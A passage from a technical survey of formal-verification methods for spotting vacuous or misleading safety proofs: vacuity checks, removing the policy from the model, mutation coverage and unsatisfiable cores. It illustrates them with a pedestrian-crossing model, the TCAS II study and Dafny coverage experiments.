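where ∨ means "or". It requires the next look to be predictable: either every possible next state has a person in it or none has. If we replace "person" with "true" throughout, the formula always holds, because the left side becomes AX true. If we replace it with "false", the right side becomes AX true. But the original formula fails in the full model, where the next look may go either way. "True" and "false" are therefore not the harshest replacements here, and a pass with both of them shows nothing.

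The original definition, which allows any formula as a replacement, has a different problem. In the empty-crossing model, each policy produces exactly one run, so every state has exactly one next state. Any formula about a state is then either true or false in the next one, so the requirement passes whatever formula replaces "person", and by this definition "person" makes no difference.

If we add a street lamp that may be on or off at each step and affects nothing else, replacing "person" with "lamp" gives a requirement that fails, because the lamp is unpredictable. "Person" is now relevant, although the people and the cart have not changed. The paper shows that adding an operator for "in the previous state" to the logic can also change the verdict, even if the requirement does not use it.

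Armoni and colleagues, who found these weaknesses in 2003, proposed a different definition for requirements about single runs. The modeller replaces every occurrence of the part with a fresh symbol x, which can be true or false at each moment of a run, in any pattern. The part is irrelevant if the requirement holds for every pattern. This catches "go and not go", since ¬(x ∧ ¬x) is true for any x.

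Gurfinkel and Chechik found that this definition has similar weaknesses in logics that describe branching futures, such as CTL. In the empty-crossing model, where every state has only one next state, the predictability formula holds for every pattern of x, so "person" still counts as irrelevant. Their own definition, bisimulation vacuity, also lets x vary in every model that behaves the same way as the original. Two models behave the same way if a single pairing of their states lets each match the other's steps. One such model has two copies of each next state. If x is true in one copy and false in the other, the formula fails, so "person" counts as relevant. Detecting bisimulation vacuity can take exponential time for CTL in general, but for requirements about all runs, such as "never harm", they reduce detecting vacuous passes to ordinary model checking.

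A careful modeller would test the occurrences of a repeated term both separately and together, because each test can miss problems that the other finds. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* gives the example "grant now, or stay up until grant". The second half already allows for a grant now, so the first half is redundant. Testing the first "grant" separately reveals this, but replacing both together does not. In "not busy and acknowledging, or busy and acknowledging", "busy" is irrelevant, but only replacing both occurrences together shows it.

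### Specifications that are vacuous before there is a model

The formula AG ¬(go ∧ ¬go) holds vacuously in every model, so engineers can find the fault without a model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops this idea for engineers who write the specification before building the system from it. A specification is inherently vacuous if making one of its parts as strict as possible gives an equivalent specification.

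An alternative definition would be that every system that meets the specification does so vacuously. The two definitions are equivalent for ordinary models, which may have several starting states, although this one looks weaker because a different part might be idle in each system. To see why they are equivalent, suppose that no part of the specification is idle in every system that meets it. Then each part matters in some system that meets the specification. We can combine these systems into one large model that may start in any of them. This model meets the specification, and every part matters somewhere in it, so it does not meet the specification vacuously.

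The framework's examples of how such specifications come about are mostly small slips. A writer may lose a negation and end up with two clauses about what happens if p holds and none about what happens if it doesn't. Beginners in temporal logic make subtler mistakes:

- For "if the error signal comes on, it stays on forever", a beginner might write AG (error → (error until error)). "Error until error" is true as soon as there is an error, so the formula is always true.
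- For "if there is no grant one cycle after a request, there can be none two cycles after it", a beginner might negate the whole conditional. The result demands a request in every cycle and forbids every grant after the first cycle.

The beginner's formula about errors would make a safety specification accept every system. The engineer would soon notice the mistake in the formula about grants, because it would make the specification reject nearly every system.

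Larger specifications become redundant because several people write them. One engineer requires ψ to happen eventually whenever the system is in mode 1, a colleague requires the same for mode 2, and a third states that the system is always in one of the two modes. Together these mean only that ψ keeps happening, whatever the mode. The specification may still be right, because the engineers might later give the two modes different requirements, but they should know what it currently means.

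The framework cites an earlier study of a real hardware block, which looked for requirements that already follow from the others. In one set of 17 formulas, nine were redundant. A redundant requirement doesn't harm a proof, but it may give a false impression of how much the proof covers.

The framework can also look for specifications that are too weak, by checking whether a system could satisfy a stricter version. Suppose every request must eventually lead to grant 1 or grant 2. One system could meet the stricter requirement that every request eventually leads to grant 1, and another could meet the same requirement for grant 2. The writer may not have wanted either version, but seeing both may make them realise that each request should lead to both grants.

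In terms of complexity class, deciding whether a specification about single runs is inherently vacuous is no harder than deciding whether any run can satisfy it. When some symbols are inputs that the system cannot control, the check takes more computation, but so does deciding whether any system could meet the specification.

A specification whose only symbol is "harm" passes this check too. AG ¬harm is not equivalent to AG false, so it is not inherently vacuous, whatever "harm" stands for. If the definition of harm contains a contradiction, the check can find it only after the modeller writes out the definition.

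### False alarms

A thorough check gives more warnings, some of little use. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, discuss a traffic light that turns green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. The light satisfies the requirement that every waiting car eventually gets a green light, but it also satisfies the stronger requirement that the light keeps turning green. A vacuity checker therefore reports that "car" makes no difference. The report is correct, but the traffic light works, and engineers who use the same requirements for many kinds of traffic light would have no reason to reword them.

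Purandare and Somenzi found a similar case in a model of the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours at a table share chopsticks. The requirement listed all the states in which a philosopher holds a given chopstick. The check showed that a shorter formula about the chopsticks alone was enough, but the two formulas were equivalent, so nothing was wrong with the proof. They considered such false alarms acceptable given the errors that the check had found elsewhere.

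Engineers don't always agree that a vacuity warning points to a real problem. According to Ben-David and Kupferman, designers faced with too many warnings may ignore all of them, including the ones about real problems. Some tools therefore report only particular kinds of vacuity. One proposal is to report only temporal antecedent failure, on the grounds that it is never debatable, and another is to report only passes that depend solely on the environment. *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) argues that the usual definitions are too broad because they count a pass as vacuous if the requirement could have passed for a trivial reason. Its method examines only the proof that the model checker produced, which also avoids extra model-checking runs.

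Ben-David and Kupferman prefer to keep all the warnings and rank them. They imagine a random run in which each symbol is independently true or false at each moment with probability ½. If the harsher requirement would be very unlikely to hold on such a run, its success in the model is surprising and deserves attention. "There is never a request" has probability 0 on a random run, because a request will eventually occur, so a warning based on it goes to the top of the list. "The light keeps turning green" has probability 1, so a warning based on it goes to the bottom.

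For requirements of the form "always ψ", which they describe as the vast majority in practice, the probability is always 0 or 1. To get a finer ranking, they drop the "always" and calculate the probability that ψ holds at a given moment. They then measure how far this falls when a harsher version takes its place. The table applies the method to the traffic light and to the crossing:

| Requirement at each moment | Probability | Harsher version | Probability | Drop |
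|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a car waits, green eventually follows | 1 | Green eventually follows | 1 | 0 |
| If a car waits, green eventually follows | 1 | No car waits | ½ | ½ |
| If a person is there, the cart does not go | ¾ | The cart does not go | ½ | ¼ |
| If a person is there, the cart does not go | ¾ | No person is there | ½ | ¼ |

The ranking separates the harmless warning from the serious one for the traffic light, but for the crossing it ranks "the cart never goes" and "nobody is ever there" equally. Anyone checking a safety proof would want to see "nobody is ever there" first, because the worst-case policy passes in that model, whereas a cart that never goes is useless but safe. The two warnings tie because the method treats every symbol as equally likely to be true or false, regardless of whether it belongs to the world or the policy.

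The ranking does help with long lists of alternatives. If a requirement allows m responses in the next step, removing one lowers the probability by only 1/2^(m+1). The drop is 1/4 with one permitted response but 1/32 with four, so a warning that the system never uses one of several permitted responses ranks lower.

Calculating these probabilities exactly can be very slow, so Ben-David and Kupferman also give a quick estimate that treats the parts of a formula as independent. The estimate is wrong when the parts are related, but usually in a helpful direction. For example, "always (p or not p)" is certain to hold, but the estimate gives "p or not p" a probability of ¾ at each moment, and so gives the whole formula a probability of 0. A requirement that can never fail therefore appears at the top of the list, where somebody will look at it. Errors in the other direction require a formula that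 contains a contradiction, which a warning about another part of the same formula would normally reveal.

Ben-David and Kupferman support the ranking with worked examples and an appeal to intuition rather than a trial on working engineers. They also stress that a low-ranked warning can still be important. For example, the regular traffic light has a property that its designer may not have known about.

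## Remove the policy and see whether the proof still succeeds

To find out whether the world model alone guarantees safety, the modeller can delete the policy, allow every action at every step, and check the same requirement again. If "never harm" still passes, the original proof shows nothing about the policy. Chechik and colleagues proposed this test in 2007. It works in cases missed by vacuity checks, which change the requirement and keep the policy. One such case is the gate that locks the cart whenever a person is on the crossing.

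### What counts as a guarantee

In their models, every variable has a rule for its next value. Some variables, such as the colour of a traffic light, belong to the policy, and the others, such as the sensor in the road, belong to the world. Deleting the policy's rules leaves an incomplete model, which the modeller could complete with any other policy. The world model guarantees a requirement if the requirement holds in every completion.

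Suppose the sensor is on at the next step if it is off or the light is green now, and off otherwise. The sensor starts on and the light starts green. "Whenever the sensor is off, it is on at the next step" follows from the sensor's rule alone, so it holds under every policy. "Whenever the sensor is off, it stays off for another step" depends on the policy. If the light stays green, the sensor never goes off and the requirement holds trivially. If the light is green only at the first step, the sensor goes off and then alternates between on and off, so the requirement fails.

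A world model can also guarantee that a requirement fails. If people in the model could walk into a stationary cart, and the specification counted that as harm, then "never harm" would fail under every policy. The modeller would have to change the model or the specification.

Checking every policy separately is hopeless even for the crossing example. A policy can depend on everything the cart has seen so far, which gives two possible situations at the first look, four at the second, and so on up to 32 at the fifth. With a choice between Go and Wait in each of these 62 situations, there are 2⁶² policies, or more than four billion billion.

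### One policy can stand in for all of them

If the requirement applies to every run, a single check is enough to determine whether any policy could do harm. The modeller inserts the most permissive policy, which may choose any action at any time, and the verifier checks every choice it could make. Any run that some policy could produce is also a run of this one, so if none of its runs contains harm, no policy can do harm. If the verifier finds a harmful run, a policy that makes the same choices in the same situations could produce it.

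In the full model of the crossing, the most permissive policy has 94 possible runs, and 31 of them end in harm. In the shortest of these, a person is there at the first look and the cart goes. The careful policy's proof in this model therefore depends on the policy. The empty-crossing model has only six runs. The cart either goes at one of the five looks or halts after five Waits. None of these runs is harmful, so this world model guarantees "never harm".

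The test gives these results even when the requirement is AG ¬harm, with "harm" as a single symbol. If the specification allows a small probability of harm, the modeller needs a numerical version of the test.

The test is also easy to run. In NuSMV, the model checker that Chechik and colleagues used, a variable without a rule can take any value at each step, so the modeller only has to delete the policy's rules and run the verifier again.

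Rerunning the proof without the policy usually takes less time than the original proof, even though the model now has more runs. NuSMV stores whole sets of states in compact graphs called decision diagrams instead of going through the runs one by one, and these graphs tend to be smaller when there are fewer rules to represent. A tool that lists states individually could take longer without the policy. But if the policy is a large neural network, the test could save a great deal of time because it doesn't need to analyse the network.

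Chechik and colleagues suggest running the test before the main proof. If the requirement passes without the policy, it will also pass with the policy, so the longer computation would add nothing.

### The aircraft collision avoidance study

They tried the method on TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that US regulators require on most airliners. TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft. When one comes too close, the system advises the pilot to climb or descend and displays a vertical speed to aim for.

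Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, had translated part of the system's 400-page specification into a model. They represented one module, Own Aircraft, in detail, and another, Other Aircraft, in a much simplified form that left most of its behaviour open. Chechik and colleagues treated Own Aircraft as the policy and Other Aircraft as the world. They then checked four requirements, all of which held in the whole model:

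| Requirement | Without Own Aircraft | Time, whole model | Time, without Own Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same situation always leads to the same advice | Holds | 20.6 s | 3.8 s |
| Advice to climb faster never changes to advice to descend faster in one step | Holds | 20.8 s | 3.8 s |
| If Other Aircraft switches from climb to descend unnoticed, the advice stays the same | Holds | 27.8 s | 3.9 s |
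| The rules for the displayed speed never conflict when the system evaluates its advice | Not guaranteed | 40.7 s | 6.1 s |

The checks were five to seven times faster without Own Aircraft. Computing all the reachable states took about four seconds, compared with 17 minutes for the whole model.

The first result was a surprise, because Own Aircraft is the module that should work out the advice. If the advice is consistent whatever Own Aircraft does, then Own Aircraft isn't really determining it. Chechik and colleagues concluded that the modeller had simplified away much of the logic for selecting the advice. A formula vacuity check could easily have missed this, since the requirement has the form AG ¬p.

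They took the second result as confirmation that Other Aircraft controlled the advice in the model. A more specific explanation is that the second requirement probably passes because somebody had already written it into the world model. When Chan and colleagues first checked the rules for the displayed speed, the requirement failed because Other Aircraft could switch from "climb faster" to "descend faster" in one step. The full specification forbids this switch, so they changed the model to forbid it too. The second requirement says that this switch never happens. The change was reasonable, but it means the later proof isn't independent evidence that the second requirement holds.

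The third requirement holds because its trigger never occurs, with or without Own Aircraft. The trigger never occurs because the language of the original specification assumes that nothing in the world can change without the system evaluating the change. A proof that relies on this assumption provides little evidence about a real system that can miss a change.

The fourth requirement does depend on Own Aircraft, but a formula vacuity check still flagged it, apparently because the rules never conflict, which makes the condition about evaluating the advice superfluous. An engineer who had only the vacuity warning might have looked for a fault in the wrong place.

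The last result also helps to explain a strange behaviour that Chan and colleagues found. TCAS II first advises the pilot to descend, then to descend faster, and then, as the situation changes, to climb. But it still displays a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute or more. According to Chechik and colleagues, the model's logic for choosing between climbing and descending does not depend on Own Aircraft, while its logic for the speed does.

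A single study of one model can't show how common the problem is, but this one shows that a serious verification project can produce a model with this fault, especially when the modellers simplify it to make the computation manageable. Counterexamples from such a model can still be useful because engineers can compare them with the specification, but passes are less trustworthy.

### The same test on a driving controller

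Selvaraj and colleagues used a similar test on their model of a car that must stop before an obstacle. Their proof shows that if the car has not passed the obstacle at the start of a control cycle, the car will not have passed it by the end. They deleted the safety controller from the cycle, so the requested acceleration went straight to the car. KeYmaera X could still prove the claim, so the original proof had not verified the safety controller, which was faulty.

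They then made the controller check whether the car could still stop after the next cycle, and removed the assumption that the requested acceleration was already cautious. This time KeYmaera X proved that the car was safe with the controller. It also proved that without the controller, the car could reach a state from which it can't stop in time.

Selvaraj and colleagues warn that this last kind of proof may be difficult for a large model, so they split it into two steps. The modeller first looks for a case in which the surroundings and the requested acceleration together violate the condition that the proof maintains, and then shows that the car's physical motion doesn't always restore the condition. If either step fails, that helps identify which part of the model is too restrictive.

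### When harm is impossible by design

Engineers often try to make harm impossible whatever the software does, so an environment guarantee does not always indicate a problem, although Chechik and colleagues say it does. If we add the gate to the full model of the crossing, even the most permissive policy passes "never harm" because the gate works as intended, not because of a modelling error.

They also count it as a problem when a requirement is really about the world but someone has credited it to the policy. The proof with the gate is valid, but it is a proof about the gate, so the reckless policy passes as easily as the careful one. Anyone who relies on it needs evidence, which testing the policy does not provide, that the real crossing has a gate, that the gate locks whenever a person is there, and that it is strong enough to hold the cart.

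The modeller can distinguish a model with the gate from one with missing pedestrians by checking for a run in which a person appears. Only the model with the gate has such a run. The modeller then deletes the gate and checks "never harm" again. If the property now fails, the gate was preventing the harm. If it still passes, something else in the model is preventing harm, and the modeller should find out what.

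Verifying the policy without the gate is also useful. The careful policy passes in the full model on its own, and the gate passes with any policy. With both proofs, the modeller can say that harm requires both the policy and the gate to fail, which is a stronger claim than the proof of the combined system supports.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s, shows why this check matters. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the earlier Therac-20 contained the same software error that played a part in the deaths at one hospital, but the Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the consequences.

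If an engineer had verified the Therac-20's software in a model that included those interlocks, the proof could have succeeded despite the error, but it would have been no use for the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software.

An interlock also has to protect against the right danger. *Therac-25 software development and design* describes the machine's interlock system, which cut the power after a hardware malfunction. That system did not protect patients from the software error.

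For AI agents, the interlock may be software. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields, which check each action an agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities.) A classical shield allows an action only if it leads to states from which the agent can still avoid harm. It works with any policy, so the shielded system should pass the removal test as long as the modeller leaves the shield in place.

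Heck and colleagues add that a shield makes actions safe only "within the assumed model". A shield built from the empty-crossing model would never block anything, because no action in that model is dangerous. The evidence therefore has to cover both the shield and the world model it was built from.

The removal test can also show that a shield is too weak. One common type blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. Heck and colleagues give an example in which this shield allows two successive actions that together exceed the permitted probability of harm.

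### Requirements that something must remain possible

Testing the most permissive policy is less conclusive when a requirement says that something must remain possible. Chechik and colleagues mention the requirement that a system can always be reset. The most permissive policy may pass because it allows resets, while a policy that blocks every reset fails.

In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi study the same difficulty with the roles reversed, where the system is fixed and its surroundings can vary. They give the example of a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches. The claim that it can always eventually serve ham is true if every customer might choose either, but false if nobody in the queue eats ham. Their method, module checking, considers every way the surroundings could rule out some of the system's options.

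*Robust Satisfaction*, by Kupferman and Vardi, describes a more general method that also allows the environment to make unpredictable choices of its own. In its example, a cash machine must guarantee that, after a customer arrives, either a deposit is possible whoever came or a withdrawal is possible whoever came. The machine passes module checking, which can remove one of these options but not both. But if the next customer may be either someone who only deposits or someone who only withdraws, neither half of the requirement holds.

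Both methods reduce to ordinary model checking with the most permissive environment when the requirement is about every run. For CTL in general, computing an exact answer can take exponential time.

Chechik and colleagues offer an algorithm for the general case that needs less computation. It marks the policy's variables as "unknown" and then calculates the requirement's truth value. If the result is "true" or "false", the requirement has that value under every policy. If the result is "unknown", the world model may or may not guarantee the requirement.

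For example, the claim "the light is green in some possible next state or not green in some possible next state" is always true, because every state has a next state. But the algorithm marks each half as "unknown" and combines them into another "unknown", even though at least one half must be true.

### Where the policy ends and the world begins

The test requires a clear boundary between the policy and the world. Chechik and colleagues assume that each variable belongs to only one side. This assumption may fail for an AI agent that edits the same files as its user, because the agent and the user both determine what the files contain.

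If the modeller counts part of the software as the world, a guarantee that comes from the software may appear to come from the world. This may have affected the TCAS II study. Chan and colleagues describe Other Aircraft as the part of TCAS II that tracks another aircraft and may issue advice about it. Own Aircraft then combines that advice with the advice about any others. The model included only one other aircraft, so there was nothing to combine, and it is not so surprising that Other Aircraft controlled the advice. Some of the apparent modelling error may come from where Chechik and colleagues drew the boundary between the software and the world.

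The model included very little of the physical world. Chan and colleagues acknowledge they could not verify that two aircraft will avoid a collision if their pilots follow the advice.

The opposite mistake, giving the policy control over too much, can hide a vacuous guarantee. If the modeller of the empty crossing lists "person" among the policy's variables, deleting the policy's rules lets people appear. "Never harm" then fails, and the modeller doesn't discover that the original model had no people in it. The most permissive policy should be able to choose any action the real policy could choose, but control nothing else. Even then, the test can't reveal harms that the model leaves out.

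### Guarantees that cover only some of the dangers

A world model may rule out one danger and leave the policy to prevent another. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) gives a small example in which action a may happen at most twice and action b must never happen. The environment performs a only once, and the controller blocks b. If we remove the controller, b becomes possible and the combined requirement fails, so the test doesn't reveal that the limit on a would hold under any controller.

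The remedy is to test each danger separately, and sometimes each time or place as well. In the version of the crossing where people can appear only at the first look, the most permissive policy can do harm at that look, so "never harm" fails, as expected, and nothing seems wrong. If the modeller instead writes one requirement for each look, those for the second to fifth looks pass without any policy, which shows that the model has no people at those looks.

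Even when every danger depends on the policy, the proof may have succeeded for a bad reason. Selvaraj and colleagues also put their faulty controller in a model without the assumption about cautious acceleration. The controller can still be proved safe, because the remaining assumption, about braking distance, forces the obstacle to move away whenever the car gets too near. If we delete the controller from this model, a car standing right behind the obstacle can accelerate into it. The proof then fails, so the removal test does not reveal the controller's fault.

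## Find out which parts of the model and policy the proof used

The faulty driving controller passed the removal test, but a list of everything its proof used would include the assumption about braking distance. An engineer could then ask whether that assumption holds for real obstacles.

Proof coverage provides such a list. An element of the model, policy or specification is covered if some change to it would make the proof fail, and uncovered if no change would. The simplest way to look for uncovered elements is mutation, which means changing one element, running the verifier again and seeing whether the proof fails.

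### Mutation and vacuity

Software testers use "coverage" to mean the share of a program that their tests run. Ball and Kupferman explain in *Vacuity in Testing* that model checking needs a different measure because a model checker may visit every reachable state, including states that don't affect the result. In 1999, researchers therefore borrowed mutation from software testing and counted a state as covered if changing the value of a variable there made the requirement false.

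Like coverage checks, vacuity checks use mutation, but they change the specification instead of the system. Kupferman argues that the two are essentially the same, because both repeat the verification with one input changed, and that researchers can use methods from one in the other. Both checks can reveal the same fault. In the empty-crossing model, a vacuity check shows that "go" makes no difference to whether the requirement AG (person → ¬go) holds, and a coverage check shows that the policy makes no difference to the proof.

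*A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) studies how mutations relate to one another and uses the order among them to improve specifications. Such an order can reduce the number of tests. In the crossing example, if a policy may choose either Go or Wait at a certain look, its runs include those of a policy that must choose Go there and those of one that must choose Wait. If "never harm" passes with the free choice, the modeller doesn't need to test the two fixed choices. The paper also treats hardware faults as mutations, so the theory applies to circuits that should keep working when a component fails.

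A mutation that only deletes behaviour can never break a requirement about every run, because it only removes runs. Disabling one branch of an "if" statement is a mutation of this kind, and it is the obvious model-checking equivalent of asking, as software testers often do, whether the tests ran both branches. For such mutations, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, suggest checking whether the requirement now passes vacuously. For example, if the modeller removes all the people from the full model of the crossing, AG (person → ¬go) still passes, but its trigger never fires, which shows that the requirement concerns the deleted behaviour.

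### Mutating the crossing example

We can write the careful policy as ten lines, two for each look: "if the crossing is clear, Go" and "if a person is there, Wait". The modeller swaps Go and Wait in one line at a time and checks AG ¬harm again. The table shows how many of these changes make the proof fail:

| World model | Wait lines that matter | Go lines that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
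| People only at the first look | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Empty-crossing model | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Full model with the gate | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the full model, the proof needs every Wait line but none of the Go lines, because a cart that waits at a clear crossing does no harm. The specification is therefore incomplete, since a cart that never moves would also satisfy it. If the modeller adds the requirement AG (clear → go), the proof needs all ten lines.

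The check also detects the empty-crossing model, even though "harm" is a single symbol in the specification AG ¬harm. When people appear only at the first look, the four idle Wait lines show where the model is missing people.

The result for the gate is harder to interpret. The gate prevents harm whatever the policy does, so changing any line of the policy leaves the system safe. Deleting the gate also leaves it safe, because the policy is careful. Changing one thing at a time therefore makes both safeguards look unnecessary, although each would prevent harm if the other failed.

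*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* defines a finer measure called the degree of responsibility. An element's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the proof still succeeds but depends on that element. If no set of changes does this, the degree is 0. With the gate in place, each Wait line has a degree of ½, because one change, deleting the gate, makes the proof depend on that line. The gate also has a degree of ½, and the Go lines have a degree of 0. Without the gate, each Wait line has a degree of 1, which makes it a single point of failure.

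Mutation can produce far too many warnings in a large design. *Attention-based Coverage Metrics* (Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman) gives this as one reason industrial tools have been slow to adopt mutation. In one of its examples, a chip must eventually grant every request, and it keeps its "grant" signal on for several steps. The requirement needs the signal only once, so it still holds if the signal is switched off at any single step, and every step appears uncovered. The paper suggests switching the signal off for the whole stretch, which gives fewer and more useful warnings.

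### Unsatisfiable cores

Testing each mutant separately takes many verification runs. A solver can provide much of the same information in a single run. Shlyakhter, Seater and colleagues, in *Debugging Overconstrained Declarative Models Using Unsatisfiable Cores*, developed the following method for Alloy:

1. The modeller combines the model with the negation of the specification, so that any solution would be a counterexample.
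2. A translator turns this into simple logical clauses and labels each clause with the part of the model or specification it came from.
3. The solver looks for a solution. If there is none, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that already contradict one another.
4. The tool uses the labels to highlight the parts of the original text that contributed to the core.

The modeller could change anything that is not highlighted without affecting the result, because the clauses in the core would still contradict one another.

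In the empty-crossing model, a core contains only the negated specification and the assumption that the crossing is always clear, with no part of the policy. For the careful policy in the full model, a core contains the negated specification and the five Wait lines, but no assumption about when people appear.

A proof that doesn't use an assumption about the world remains valid even if that assumption is false, but a proof that doesn't use the policy provides no evidence that the policy is safe.

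### How to read a core

A core can point to three kinds of fault:

- The model may be overconstrained if the core leaves out the specification or contains only a small part of the system.
- The specification may be true of any system if the core contains nothing else.
- The specification may be too weak if the core leaves out parts of the system that the modeller meant to test.

If a core contains the specification and only a small part of the system, the model could be overconstrained or the specification could be weak, so the modeller has to look at what is missing from the core.

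Shlyakhter and colleagues give an example of overconstraint in a model of a web cache, which stores copies of pages from other servers. Alloy confirmed that users always receive an up-to-date page, but the core did not include the rule for updating the cache. The model counted the cache as a server and assumed that every server holds only up-to-date pages, so it assumed the conclusion. One of the researchers had made this mistake while simplifying a larger model.

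When they restricted the assumption to the servers that own the pages, nearly everything in the model became relevant. The main exception was the part about where the cache gets its pages, which suggested they should also check that the pages are authentic.

Torlak, Chang and Jackson's *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications* gives an example of a weak specification. Their model defines when a choice of true and false values satisfies a set of logical clauses. They check that any choice that satisfies the whole set also satisfies every subset. The claim is correct, but the core includes only one rule from the definition, that every clause must contain something true. So the check would still have passed if they had forgotten to require that nothing is both true and false.

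Alloy considers only examples up to a chosen size, so a claim may also pass because the limit is too low. Torlak and colleagues describe a false claim that passes when the limit is two objects of each kind. As they raise the limit, the core includes more of the model, until Alloy finds a counterexample at five.

A model can be overconstrained even when the core is large. Shlyakhter and colleagues tested their method on a model that they knew contained a mistake. It described Iolus, a system for sending encrypted messages to groups, and required everyone in a group to share a key, when only the members of a subgroup should. This excluded many legitimate runs, but the proof still needed most of the model for the remaining runs, so the core didn't reveal the mistake.

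Restricting the check to runs with at least three key servers revealed the mistake. The core then left out both the specification and the rules for moving from one state to the next. In the crossing example, the modeller can similarly restrict the check to runs where a person appears at the third look. If the model allows no people at that look, the restriction contradicts the model, and the solver can return a core without the policy or the specification.

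### Cores are not unique or minimal

The same proof can have several cores. In the full model with the gate, one core contains the rule for the gate and another contains the five Wait lines, each along with the negated specification. If the solver returns the second, the modeller may conclude that the proof depends on the policy, although the gate alone would be enough. A premise is indispensable only if it belongs to every core. The modeller can test this by deleting the premise and trying the proof again.

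A single core is more useful for deciding which assumptions about the world need evidence. The premises in any core are enough for the proof, so an engineer who can establish them does not need to establish the rest.

Cores can also contain unnecessary premises. A core is minimal if removing any one of its premises makes the rest consistent, but solvers don't usually guarantee minimal cores. For 21 problems, Torlak and colleagues compared minimal cores with the cores from a single solver run. The single-run cores were on average 2.4 times as large, and 20 of them contained at least half of the original constraints, compared with seven of the minimal cores.

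Unnecessary premises lead to false negatives. If the core includes a part of the policy that the proof doesn't need, the modeller gets no warning. The remedy is to remove premises from the core one at a time and use the solver to check whether the others still contradict one another. Torlak and colleagues made this faster by reusing conclusions from the solver's earlier attempts. On the hardest problems, their method was about 29 times as fast as the basic one. But even a minimal core can give a false negative when there are several minimal cores, as in the example with the gate.

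### Proofs about runs of any length

Alloy's method works for examples of limited size. To prove a requirement for runs of any length, verifiers often use induction, showing that the starting state is safe and that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state. If the second part fails, the verifier can try to complete the proof by first proving additional facts about the system, called lemmas.

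*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) defines an inductive validity core as a subset of the system's rules that is enough to prove a given safety property. In one example, a program combines each new input with its previous output, takes the absolute value of the result, and adds this to a running total. The total can never be negative, however the program combines the two numbers, so a minimal core for proving this leaves out the rule for combining them. Tracing which variables affect the total would not show that the proof can do without this rule, because the rule does affect the total.

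Deleting each rule in turn and retrying the proof would produce a minimal core, but any attempt might never finish. Ghassabani and colleagues therefore reuse the proof the verifier has already found. They first discard any lemmas it doesn't need, since an unnecessary lemma can bring unnecessary rules into the core. They then use the solver to find which rules the remaining proof uses.

### The Amazon study

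Tomb and Anjali Joshi, both at Amazon, added coverage analysis to Dafny and tested it on four collections of code. Their version of Dafny attaches labels to the code and its specifications, and the solver reports which labels appear in the core. The meaning of a missing label depends on what it was attached to:

- If it was a goal, the proof of that goal is vacuous.
- If it was an assumption, the proof doesn't need it.
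- If it was a line of code, either the specification does not constrain that line or no run reaches it.

The table shows the number of goals in each collection, how much longer the solver took with coverage analysis, and how many warnings it produced:

| Code | Goals | Extra time, total | Extra time, median | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2,122 | 40% | 1% | 38 |
| AWS Cryptographic Material Providers Library | 4,981 | 66% | 3% | 301 |
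| Private project | 11,042 | 73% | −4% | 78 |
| Dafny standard library | 4,647 | 20% | 6% | 290 |

The median is much lower than the total because a few very hard queries took most of the extra time. Coverage analysis also made some proofs less reliable. When Tomb and Joshi repeatedly made small, random, meaning-preserving changes to the solver's queries, turning on the analysis raised failures from 18 to 85 on the private project and from 13 to 42 on the standard library.

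About three-quarters of the 707 warnings were about unnecessary assumptions or assertions, which engineers can usually remove. Others were about unreachable code, deliberate proofs by contradiction, and places where a programmer had written "assume false" to avoid a difficult proof.

The most serious problem was a contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms, concerning newly created objects in memory. It caused 69 of the warnings in the Material Providers Library, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it. The library's programmers could not have found it by checking their own assumptions, because Dafny had added it.

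On the private project, coverage analysis gave 78 warnings, while Boogie's smoke tests gave 2,897 and took about 30% longer. Tomb and Joshi considered 2,897 warnings too many for developers to examine. They didn't classify these warnings, so the comparison doesn't show how many pointed to real problems. They could compare the two methods only on this project because Boogie's smoke tests failed on many of the others. The number of warnings depends on the tool and the code. Frama-C's smoke tests, for example, gave only 37 on the smart-card software.

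Coverage analysis is much less effective at detecting specifications that are too weak. Suppose a function should calculate a person's height, but its specification requires only that the result be positive. The proof may use every line of the function, even if the function returns the wrong height.

*ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) compared coverage with human judgements of 252 verified Dafny programs. With minimised cores, the tool detected 13 of the 34 cases in which reviewers had judged the specification of a program's result too weak. Without minimising, it detected 11 of 35. It did not flag any strong specifications, so a warning is more informative than a clean result.

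### Add hazards to the world model

The modeller can also mutate the world model by adding a hazard or relaxing an assumption, and record which changes make the proof fail. Adding one hazard at a time to the empty-crossing model separates the three policies:

| Hazard added to the empty-crossing model | Careful | Reckless | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person may be there at the first look | Passes | Fails | Fails |
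| A person may be there at the third look | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A person may step out after a clear look | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The reckless policy passes when there is a person at the third look because the cart has already gone. The worst-case policy passes in the last row because none of its looks shows a person, so the cart never goes. Surviving a particular hazard therefore doesn't by itself make one policy safer than another.

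*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* develops a general method for such comparisons. It represents a deviation as a set of transitions added to the world model. The safe envelope is the set of the largest deviations under which the system still meets its specification. The user can exclude physically impossible deviations. One system is at least as robust as another if its envelope covers every deviation the other can tolerate.

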